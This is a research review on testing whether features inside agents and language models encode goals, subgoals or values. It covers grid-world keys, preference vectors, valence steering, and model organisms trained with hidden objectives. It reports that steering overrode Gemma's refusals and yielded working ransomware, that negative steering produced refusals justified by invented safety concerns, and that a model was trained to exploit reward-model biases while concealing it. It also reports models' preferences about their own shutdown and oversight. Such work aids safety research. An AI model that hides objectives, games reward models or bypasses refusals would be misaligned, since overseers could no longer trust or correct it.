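Removing the door from the key-and-door grid is a case of contingency degradation. While the door is locked, the agent reaches the exit with the key but not without it, so ΔP is 1 − 0 = 1. Once the door is gone, it reaches the exit either way, so ΔP is 1 − 1 = 0. Giving the agent a key that doesn't fit also lowers ΔP to 0, but then the agent can't reach the exit.

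Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn a similar idea into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, if Bob burns down his garage but would no longer want to if he got the insurance money anyway, he intends to collect the insurance.

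This definition counts useful intermediate steps as intended, so both the exit-seeker and the key-collector intend to get the key. If either already had a key, it would have no reason to walk to where keys usually lie. Guaranteeing the exit distinguishes them, because only the key-collector then continues to fetch the key.

### Predictions for a target feature

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the current value of the outcome. A researcher can change either, both or neither, which gives four conditions. A fifth condition, in which the key itself is worthless, helps to identify heuristics.

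In each condition, the researcher records how active the feature is and how strongly it affects the agent's actions. To measure the effect, the researcher removes the feature's activity and checks how much less often the agent goes to the key. Adding activity instead would be misleading, because if the feature represents "fetch this next", switching it on could send the agent to a key it would otherwise have ignored.

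| Condition | Key as final goal | Key as subgoal | Heuristic "go to the nearest object" | Key's location, in an exit-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed, exit wanted | Active, pulls | Active, pulls | Active, pulls | Active, pulls |
| Key useless, exit wanted | Active, pulls | Inactive | Active, pulls | Active, no pull |
| Key needed, exit worthless | Active, pulls | Inactive | Active, pulls | Active, no pull |
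| Key useless, exit worthless | Active, pulls | Inactive | Active, pulls | Active, no pull |
| Key worthless and useless, exit wanted | Inactive | Inactive | Active, pulls | Active, no pull |

The subgoal column follows from the definition of a subgoal. If the key matters only for what it leads to, the agent should ignore it once it leads to nothing useful.

The last column shows why the researcher needs both measurements. A signal for the key's location stays active as long as there is a key, like the cheese channels in the maze network, but its pull depends on the agent's goal. In a key-collector, the same signal would pull in the first four conditions and stop only in the fifth. Activity helps identify what the feature encodes, while pull gives information about the agent. A network may well have no separate feature for "key as subgoal", only a location signal that other parts of the network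 use when it is relevant.

Removing the door changes both what the agent sees and whether the key is useful, so it cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the exit from one that follows the heuristic "if there is a locked door, go to the key". Both fetch the key when the door is there and ignore it otherwise. They differ when the door is locked and the exit is worthless, because only the agent following the heuristic still goes to the key.

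One can express this as a single number. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent fetches the key, and calculate

D = (p_needed,wanted − p_useless,wanted) − (p_needed,worthless − p_useless,worthless).

For a pure subgoal, D = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. For a final goal, D = (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 0, and for the door heuristic, D = (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0. Real agents will often score between 0 and 1, which would suggest that several of these explanations are partly true.

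### A language model with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in the first two conditions, but examined only its behaviour in these tests. With up to 30 moves per run, the model reached the exit in 100% of runs with a locked door and 98.9% of runs without one. The share of runs in which it fetched the key fell from 100% with the locked door to 17% without it.

The large drop fits a subgoal, but it also fits the door heuristic. All the grids with keys used the same prompt, which included an explicit instruction to go to the key first if a door blocks the way. The model could have followed this instruction without working out what the key was for. The drop does count strongly against the key being an important final goal, since a model that wanted the key for its own sake would have fetched it in both sets of runs.

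The remaining 17% could come from the association with games that the researchers suspect. But the prompt also describes keys and doors at length, even when the grid has no door, and that description could draw the model's attention to the key. Running the same grids without that passage would help separate these explanations.

Without the door, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal, so the finding that 75% of wrong moves led towards the key is based on a small number of mistakes. Some wrong moves would lead towards the key's square by chance, and how many depends on the layout. Testing the model on identical grids without a key would show how much the key increases that share.

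The researchers did make such a comparison for the grids with two equally short paths, using about 100 pairs of runs.

| | Key on one path | No key |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the exit | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that picked up the key | 67.3% | – |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards the path with the key and that this lowers its success. The evidence for lower success is weak, because the difference is about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance, and the share of optimal moves rose. To judge the bias, we need to know how often the model takes the same path when there is no key on it. Taking the key path 67.3% of the time shows a clear preference for the key if the model otherwise takes each path half the time, but the key may have had little effect if the model already prefers that side. The routes with and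 without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average, but the model picks its moves partly at random, so two runs on the same grid would also differ.

Taking the key in this grid adds no steps, so even a slight preference for it would lead the model to take it. To measure the strength of that preference, researchers could lengthen the path with the key one step at a time until the model stops choosing that path. If the model stops after a single extra step, its preference for the key only breaks ties between paths of equal length.

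Arghal and colleagues also tested for a simpler kind of heuristic, a fixed tendency such as the maze network's pull towards the top-right corner. On grids without keys, they rotated, mirrored or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the exit. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so it is unlikely to rely on such a tendency.

### Probes that did not cover the key

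The grids that Arghal and colleagues used to train their map-reading probes contained no keys or doors, so the probes had no label for either. The probes' accuracy of up to 75.7% therefore doesn't show whether the model represents a key as a means or an end.

On the same kind of grid, the researchers trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It had to predict all ten at once so that it could not use its earlier predictions to work out later moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using those from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning gave slightly better predictions. The first five moves were all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

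Decoded plans could help show whether the key is a subgoal. When the model is about to fetch the key, a plan that continues to the door and the exit would suggest that it is, and a plan that ends at the key would be evidence against this. But the test requires decoding at least ten moves accurately, and the decoder rarely gets five right.

The patching experiments provide little help, because only edits to every layer at once had an effect. Patching every layer at the words that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so the result confirms that the model uses its input but does not locate the goal. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply confuse the model.

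### An experiment on the key

The existing set-up would need only moderate changes to test whether the key is a means or an end:

1. *Build matched grids.* Keep the agent and the key in the same places, and vary whether the door is locked and whether the exit matters. To make the exit worthless, have the prompt name another square as the target, on the agent's side of the door.
2. *Train two probes.* One reads the key's position and the other predicts whether the model will fetch the key next. Compare both with a baseline probe that receives the full prompt, since the text already reveals the condition.
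3. *Break the link in a new way.* A probe that separates needed keys from useless ones may only have learned to detect a door. Test it on grids where the door is still locked but the key is for a different door.
4. *Measure the pull.* Remove the activity that the probes identified and count how often the model still fetches the key in each condition. Edit several layers together, and use random directions of the same size as a control.
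5. *Examine the runs with a useless key.* If the "fetch next" feature is active only when the model needs the key, and also in the 17% of runs where it takes a useless one, the model may have wrongly treated the key as necessary. If only the position feature is active in those runs, an association with keys is more likely. This step would require several hundred runs.

Even a clear result would show only whether the model seeks the key as a means to the exit. The model aims for the exit because the prompt names it. If the model abandons the exit as soon as the prompt names another square, reaching the exit was itself a means of following the prompt. One could then test whether following the prompt serves some further end, and so on. These tests can therefore identify an outcome as a final goal only relative to the further ends that someone has thought to remove.

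### Persistence without a final goal

The main objection to these tests is that a trained network may keep fetching the key because it hasn't detected the change. This is almost certain to happen with a reinforcement-learning agent if the researcher only sets the reward for the exit to zero. Agents usually don't observe their reward, so a network with frozen weights behaves exactly as before, whatever its final goal is.

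*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to devalue an outcome for an AI agent. The researcher can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The first method works only if the agent learns during that phase. Even then, an agent that stores an expected value for every state might lower the exit's value but not the key's. It would then keep fetching the key, although the key was only a means to the exit.

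Rats show a similar pattern. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sucrose. After a session with sucrose, they injected half the rats immediately with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

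In a second experiment, the researchers let some of the rats taste the sucrose again before the test, and these rats also cut back on the first action. So the rats in the first experiment had not been pressing or pulling for its own sake. The devaluation had not yet affected the first action, for reasons that Balleine and colleagues leave partly open. The key is likewise the first step toward the exit, so continuing to pursue it is weak evidence that it is a final goal.

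A useful control is to check another behaviour that should change if the agent has registered the new situation. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats whose food had been devalued pressed the lever about as much as rats whose food was still good, but they visited the food tray less. This showed that they had registered the change, so the researchers could attribute the pressing to habit. In the grid, one could place the agent next to the open doorway with the key far away. If it walks straight through, it can recognise an open doorway, at least from there.

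Probes can also help to check what the agent has registered, but they add errors of their own. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from the model's activations and compared the model's moves with the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map, and the researchers attribute many of the model's mistakes to an inaccurate internal map. Yet the true grid explained the moves better overall, since about 87% of them were optimal on it, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. Most of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. Some of the map's errors probably come from the probe, so a decoded map without a door would not prove that the model had noticed the door was missing.

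If the agent has registered the change and still fetches the key, it may be acting from habit. Even skilful behaviour can be habitual. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats pressed the correct lever for each of two signals, yet devaluing the food made no difference until the test delivered that food. But long training doesn't guarantee a habit. In many experiments reviewed in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people. A researcher therefore can't assume that a heavily trained network is acting from habit, and has to test this by making the key worthless or by putting a flowerpot where the key used to be.

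Any unfamiliar grid may disturb a network, so the researcher should also test a harmless change, such as removing a piece of wall that doesn't affect the route. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a comparable control, in which each mouse took the test once after filling up on the flavour it had worked for and once after filling up on a different one. The comparison can be stricter with a frozen network than with any animal, because the researcher can run the network from exactly the same state as often as necessary.

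An agent is more likely to understand the changed situation if it has trained on it. Agents that had trained partly without monsters, for example, did not hoard shields once the monsters were gone. But retraining may also change what the agent wants or teach it a new heuristic. An agent that has often seen worthless red exits could learn to ignore keys whenever an exit is red. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* warns that simple tasks can be solved in many ways. The final test should therefore use a kind of devaluation that did not occur in training.

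### The care that a subgoal requires

Another clue is how an agent treats other things while it fetches the key. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that subgoals carry constraints that final goals lack. In their example of a baker looking for cocoa, the baker takes care of the eggs and the oven only until the cake is done.

Their second example is a chef whose final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. The chef is baking a cake for one customer but doesn't know what others will order, so the chef should avoid wasting ingredients or ruining tools that future dishes might need. The chef also shares the kitchen with other chefs, and has to put the eggs back where they expect them or tell them where the eggs are. A chef who cared only about this cake might take all the clean plates and counter space, while one who bakes it for the restaurant keeps them available to everyone.

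Suppose the shortest path to the key in the grid crosses a button that permanently seals the exit, while a longer path avoids the button. The exit-seeker takes the longer path. An agent that wants only the key takes the shorter one, and so does an agent that walks to the nearest object. A feature that represents the key as a subgoal should therefore push the agent less strongly towards the short path when the button is there, even though the key and the door haven't changed.

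The agent's behavior after the door opens is also evidence of its goal. The exit-seeker no longer needs the key and would give it up for a shortcut, while a key-collector would keep it, unless it only cares about picking keys up.

Wentworth and Lorell give no experimental evidence, and they leave the exact form of the constraints to future research. They also accept that the constraints may protect only what serves the same final goal. For example, the chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. They answer that many goals need the same resources, so an agent that avoids interfering with those resources would mostly stay out of everyone's way. This argument depends on how much different agents' needs overlap.

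Another weakness of the signature as a test is that an agent can have more than one reason to be careful. A key-collector that expects another key in the next grid also needs the exit, so it will avoid the button just as the exit-seeker does. Avoiding the button therefore shows only that the agent has some use for the exit. To tell the two agents apart, the researcher has to run the test on the last grid, with an agent that knows no more keys will follow.

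## Judging whether a preference feature shows what a language model values

In the grid, researchers know what the key is for and can break the link between the key and the exit. They have much more difficulty saying what purpose solving an equation instead of writing a poem serves for a language model. Yet a model offered both tasks often consistently favours one, and researchers have looked for an internal state that represents how much it favours each. Such a state may not directly show what the model values.

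### Fitting a utility score to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed language models short descriptions of two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked them to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which they would prefer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked each question several times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

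They then fitted a *Thurstonian model* to these choices. It gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The fitting procedure adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. Only differences between averages matter, so a utility of 0 does not mean that the model is indifferent to an outcome.

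A good fit requires the choices to be consistent with one another. If a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, no set of averages can reproduce its choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models about 500 outcomes and found that the probability of such a cycle fell with model size, to below 1% for the largest models. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense.

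But a lack of cycles is weak evidence of values. A program that always picks the longer sentence is following a heuristic, yet it would never produce a cycle, and its utility function would be sentence length.

### How coherent the preferences are

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that real values should carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, forming a seven-rung ladder for each outcome. One ladder has a faint flicker of contentment at the bottom, "A human is happy for ten minutes" in the middle and the most intense happiness of the person's life at the top.

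*Incoherent Values?*, a summary from the researchers' lab, MINT, reports that models ordered the rungs of a ladder with an average accuracy of 97.3% when they compared the rungs with one another. They did worse when they compared every rung with the same unrelated statement. A coherent model should choose the ladder option at least as often on each higher rung, but on average models did this for only 59.5% of the combinations of ladder and statement. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared human happiness with saving an alligator from death. It chose happiness less often when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and less often again at the top rung.

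The scores ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% without reasoning, and 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% with it.

The test is deliberately strict, since a single small dip anywhere on the seven rungs counts as a failure. Wording may also contribute to the dips, as one of the alligator dips occurred at the middle rung of the happiness ladder, where the text is much shorter than on the rungs next to it. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot, whereas neighbouring rungs differ only slightly, so a model can rank the random outcomes reliably and still put neighbouring rungs in the wrong order.

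A rough ranking of a model's values may still fail to predict what the model does in other situations. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (2026), Hua, Engels and colleagues ranked values by how models answered questions that set two values against each other. The rankings only sometimes predicted the models' behaviour on other questions.

### A preference vector in Gemma

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that the model carries out instead of hypothetical outcomes. The researchers offered Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to complete. From these choices, they fitted a utility to each of 6,000 tasks, which included everyday requests, maths problems and harmful requests.

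They were looking for an *evaluative representation*, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. In their example, one can represent ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive). They required that the state predict what the model prefers, that it change when the model's preference changes, and that editing it change the model's choice.

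To test the first condition, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task, so the probe could not detect which of two tasks the model was about to pick. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at r = 0.867. When they left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlation was 0.834. The figures for a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, were 0.943 and 0.872. They call the direction given by the probe's weights the *preference vector*.

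Such a probe could do well by recognising topics, because Gemma rarely chooses harmful requests. But the probes on Gemma and Qwen beat a baseline probe trained on a separate text encoder's representation of the task, and the margin was wider on topics left out of training. Gilg and colleagues point out that the baseline may also contain some evaluative information, because they trained it on the same utilities.

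### Changing the preference but not the task

A stronger test keeps the task the same and changes the *persona*, or character, that the model adopts. Language models play a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can give them other tastes. When Gilg and colleagues told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the change in the vector's score for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add an interest or an aversion. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task that matched the new interest or aversion had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks.

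One test used an evil persona who enjoys other people's suffering. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, filled in an answer that complied with each request, and read the score at the end of the answer. The table shows the average score for harmful conversations minus the average for harmless ones.

| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
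| Text-encoder baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the harmful conversations scored higher on the vector but still scored lower on the baseline. Another persona, which claimed to have an inner life, narrowed the gap without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the reversal.

The sign changed only in Gemma at the end of the answer. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero but stayed negative.

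The probe also weakly predicted the evil persona's own choices, with a correlation of 0.243 between its predictions and that persona's utilities. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the default assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. For all six personas the researchers tested, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the persona's utilities than the assistant's utilities did. Different personas therefore seem to share part of the representation.

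### Making the model choose either task

For the third condition, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector at the words of the first task and subtracted it at the words of the second. At a strength of −0.06 times the activations' normal size, Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time, and at +0.06 about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

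The same vector also steered the six other personas, raising how often they chose the steered task from about 5% to 95% on average. It could even make the evil persona pick a helpful task. This counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because that should have moved the evil persona towards the harmful task.

Steering also overrode refusals. Steering every token at a strength of +0.05 raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and some of its answers contained working ransomware. At −0.05, it refused some harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. But the vector does more than control refusal, because under strong positive steering the model sometimes turned down a task as beneath it.

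Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector meets all three conditions in Gemma and is therefore an evaluative representation. In Qwen it meets only the first two. Their probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen, but steering moved the choice by only 0.06, versus 0.94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and they suspect that Qwen is harder to steer because it routes each token through only some parts of the network.

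The vector also fails one of the control interventions described earlier. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of the model's choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. So although the vector can determine a choice, Gemma does not need it to choose. The researchers think the computation is probably spread over many directions, and they claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one.

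### From steering to values

Changing a model's choices by editing the vector doesn't show what the model values, because the edit works on almost any option, including ones the model would otherwise refuse. Similarly, someone who alters the judges' score sheets at a skating competition can make any skater win, which shows that the sheets decide the medal but not which skater the judges preferred. To find out what the model values, one has to measure how active the vector is for each option before any edit.

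A state can control the choice without encoding an evaluation of the options. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. In a follow-up on 200 prompts, this reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the copied activations still reversed it about 31% of the time. By the end of the prompt, the activations partly encode "pick the second option" regardless of what that option is, which isn't a value even though it can be used to steer choices.

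Evidence about what the model favours has to come from the unsteered scores. On tasks like those in the training data, these scores add little information beyond the model's choices, because the researchers trained the probe to reproduce those choices. The scores are more informative when they predict choices the probe was not trained on, such as those on left-out topics or with new personas.

Steering can help if the researcher measures how much is needed to change the model's choice. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, negative steering reliably prevented the model from choosing that task, but positive steering made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest that ordinary tasks already score close to the maximum. The steering strength needed to make a model indifferent between two tasks could also measure how strongly it originally preferred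 one of them, provided that the same strength has the same effect on every task.

The scores also depend on the persona. Under the evil persona, positive steering raised the average evil rating of answers to open-ended questions from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default assistant, the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength. The direction thus represents what the current character considers good, so a researcher who knows only the direction can't tell whether boosting it will make a model kinder or crueller.

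The evidence is less clear when training, rather than a prompt, changes the character. A probe trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the model, including a misaligned one, better than the original model's preferences did. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the probe for the default assistant correlated at only −0.10 with the model's new preferences. If training gives a model new values, an old probe may miss them when a developer would most want to rely on it.

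The vector also separates true from false statements in Gemma, with averages about 1.9 standard deviations apart, though the model presumably doesn't want the true statements to be true. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher. One explanation is that the vector marks whatever is the right thing to say or do in the current role. That would be true statements and harmless answers for the assistant, false statements for the liar, and harmful answers for the evil persona.

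This explanation also fits the steering results, because if an edit makes a helpful task look appropriate to the evil persona, the persona will pick it. Gilg and colleagues argue only against the simpler idea that the vector increases obedience to the persona prompt. They accept that other explanations, involving instructions or how much a task stands out, remain possible.

### Liked for its own sake or likely to succeed

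Even if the vector does encode how much the current character favours a task, there could be several reasons for that preference. The model could favour a maths problem for its own sake, because it expects to solve it, or because correct answers earned approval in training. As with reward and expected value, choices in a single setting aren't enough to tell these reasons apart.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, that does seem to encode an expected value. "Value" here means the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goal, not something the model cares about. The researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Using the first paragraph written after the player had worked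 out the rule, they calculated the *value axis* as the average of the activations after the dash (or whatever the rule required) minus the average before it.

The axis also works outside this game. After Qwen attempted a competition maths problem, the researchers asked whether its answer was correct. Activations along the axis were higher when they filled in "yes" than when they filled in "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the activations do not simply reflect the word "yes". Activations also fell just before the model changed its approach with a phrase such as "Wait". Steering upwards along the axis made the model less likely to correct itself, and steering downwards had the opposite effect.

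Among real questions from users, those that scored highest on this axis asked the model to extract facts from a passage in a fixed format, and "is Taiwan China?" was among the lowest. The researchers attribute this to the model being more confident about precisely defined requests than about politically sensitive ones. Someone who took the axis for a measure of preference would conclude that the model particularly likes extracting facts, which may not be true.

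Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the axis affects choices. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely. The preferred word had the highest score of the four or five options in 21% of trials before this training and 36.2% afterwards, but this increase occurred only when the word appeared in the model's own answer. For ten of these copies, the researchers also measured the word in the user's list, where the figure hardly changed (19.3% before and 20.2% after).

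Similarly, when the researchers steered an option in the user's list upward along the value axis, the original model did not choose it more often. Steering along a second direction, the *boundary axis*, did increase how often the model chose the steered word, from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers had built this axis by comparing the paragraph written after the player's first success with the successful attempt, which the player wrote before receiving any positive feedback. They think it encodes a general sense of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

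A model can therefore represent "this is going well" separately from "this option is good". The preference vector behaves more like the boundary axis, because steering an option along it changes the model's choice. This comparison is indirect, since the studies used different models and different kinds of options. If "good" means likely to earn approval, the boundary axis may itself encode an expected value.

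The two signals are not fully independent either. Jiang and colleagues asked the retrained models to write code with their preferred word in variable names. The models wrote fewer comments, as they did when steered upward along the value axis. Training a model to favour a word therefore also made it behave more confidently on an unrelated task.

Researchers could test whether the preference vector reflects final goals or expected results by telling the model that a maths problem has no solution, or that nobody will read the answer. If the score falls, at least part of it depended on expected success or approval. If the score stays the same, and other behaviour shows that the model has taken in the new information, it is more likely that the model favours the task for its own sake.

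### Choosing after the steering has stopped

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) stopped steering a model before asking it to choose. *Valence* is how good or bad a state is. They built a valence vector by subtracting the model's average activations on short passages about distress, dread and similar states from its average on passages about contentment, relief and similar states. The model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and described each visit. The researchers steered it with this vector during its visits to one zone, switched the steering off, and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

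Positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, but the descriptions it wrote could have caused this. A steered model wrote about birdsong and forest paths, or about oppressive silence and dread, and could read those descriptions when choosing a zone. In a second version, the model therefore wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the finished text again and steered it only during the passages about one zone. This left the text unchanged and altered only the *KV cache*, the record of intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier words and uses when it writes new ones.

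They measured the preference for the steered zone S over the unsteered zone U as

m = log p(S) − log p(U),

and subtracted the same quantity for the unsteered cache. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds of choosing S by about 2.7. The effect grew with the strength of the steering and was clear in five of the seven models. It was not robust in Qwen3-32B or in Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues had steered so successfully.

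This design adds less than "steering off" may suggest, because the model still uses the edited cache when it chooses. Gilg and colleagues also edited only the words of the tasks, not the answer, but those words were the options inside the question. Berg and Kaiser edited earlier passages, so their models had to connect a zone's name in the question with what had happened there before. Their experiment shows that a good or bad state can become attached to an option and influence a later choice without appearing in the text.

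Steering might make a model more likely to name an option only by making that option stand out, an objection that also applies to the preference vector. To address this, Berg and Kaiser ran another control in which they asked which zone the model would prefer to *avoid*. In every model with a clear effect, positive steering made it less likely to name the zone in answer to this question. If the option merely stood out, the model should have named it more often under both questions. Asking Gemma which task it would rather not do would be a similar test of the preference vector.

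The experiment can't show what a model values when nobody steers it, since the researchers assigned the good state to a zone at random. But the cache seems to record that the zone is good, rather than that the model felt good there. When the same passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering them moved the model's own choice by about as much (99% to 108% of the original effect in three models). Models also predicted that someone who had never been to either zone would prefer the positively steered one.

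Berg and Kaiser also followed OLMo-2-32B through its training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and was still small after training on example conversations. It reached about its final size after preference training with DPO. Yet the valence vector pointed in almost the same direction at every stage. The base model could apparently represent good and bad states but did not use those representations to make choices, and preference training seems to have linked the two.

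Another explanation is that the base model had not learned to answer this kind of question. The pleasant and unpleasant *descriptions* hardly influenced it either, even though it could read them directly. GLM-4.5 Base's low score on the ladders may have the same explanation. MINT takes that score as support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible personas, from which later training selects, but a model with no practice at forced choices might also answer erratically.

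In a last experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo a tool that removed an unexplained "adjustment" to its internal state. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns when the adjustment was strong negative steering, 4% to 5% when it was positive and about 7% when it was random. This is closer to pursuing an outcome than choosing between two zones, because the model took an action that ended the negative state. But the gloomy text it had been writing was also in its context, and it may have used the tool to fix that. It rarely used a second tool to give itself positive steering, so the result does not suggest a general drive towards positive states.

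### A role in choice or stability across contexts

Whether any of this amounts to values depends partly on what a preference is. On one view, a preference is whatever plays the right role in choice. A system has preferences if it has an internal state that encodes ratings of the options, changes when those ratings change and helps determine what the system does, whether or not the system feels anything. Gilg and colleagues' three conditions follow this approach. On this view, the preference vector is at least part of how Gemma prefers one task to another, and its dependence on the persona is no objection, since people's preferences also vary with their mood and who they are with.

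The other view requires values to be stable. Ajayi and colleagues connect values with trust. Nobody can rely on a model if its choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in a related one, however reasonable each choice looks. On this view, a state that favours kindness under one prompt and cruelty under the next would not be one of the model's values, even if it determined every choice. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving their own shutdown, deletion and oversight by humans. According to Berg and Kaiser's summary, the models had some graded preferences, but these were often not coherent.

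One way to reconcile the two views is to attribute preferences to the persona instead of the model. The evil persona and the default assistant might each be fairly consistent, with both using a scale that the network supplies. Gilg and colleagues lean towards this view. They looked for a single underlying set of preferences that the probes for all personas would be biased towards, and found no clear sign of one. They also suggest that if having interests of one's own requires broadly consistent preferences, personas are better candidates than models for having such interests.

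The stability view is more useful for identifying final goals, because we look for goals to predict what a system will do in untested situations. Showing that a feature influences choices is not enough for that, since a heuristic like "pick the second option" influences them too. But a stable preference is not necessarily a final goal. A model might favour tasks with clear right answers under every persona and prompt, but only because such tasks tend to earn approval.

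## Trying the methods on models whose objective is known

When a researcher reports that a direction in Gemma encodes what the model favours, nobody can check the claim against a known answer. Researchers therefore also try their methods on *model organisms*, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden objective or behaviour. If a method misses an objective that was trained in on purpose, it deserves little trust on objectives that arise by accident. Even a method that succeeds may have detected a by-product of the training rather than a goal.

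### A model trained to please reward models

Several of these tests use a model from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025). The model's hidden objective concerns *reward models*, networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use these predictions as the reward when training a language model, so the language model can score well with a bad answer wherever the reward model is wrong.

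*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained in two stages. The first stage used a collection of text that included invented documents about a fictional research paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. The fictional paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and some are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage used examples and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

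That leaves five preferences that the model had read about but never practised, which can be used to test whether it has one objective or 47 separate habits. A model that tries to please reward models should act on all 52 preferences, whereas a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes gives a model no reason to act on the other preferences. However, reading alone can change behaviour. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), models trained on documents about how a fictitious assistant behaved acted the same way once a prompt told them to be that assistant. The test should therefore compare the model with a copy that has read about the five preferences but skipped the second stage.

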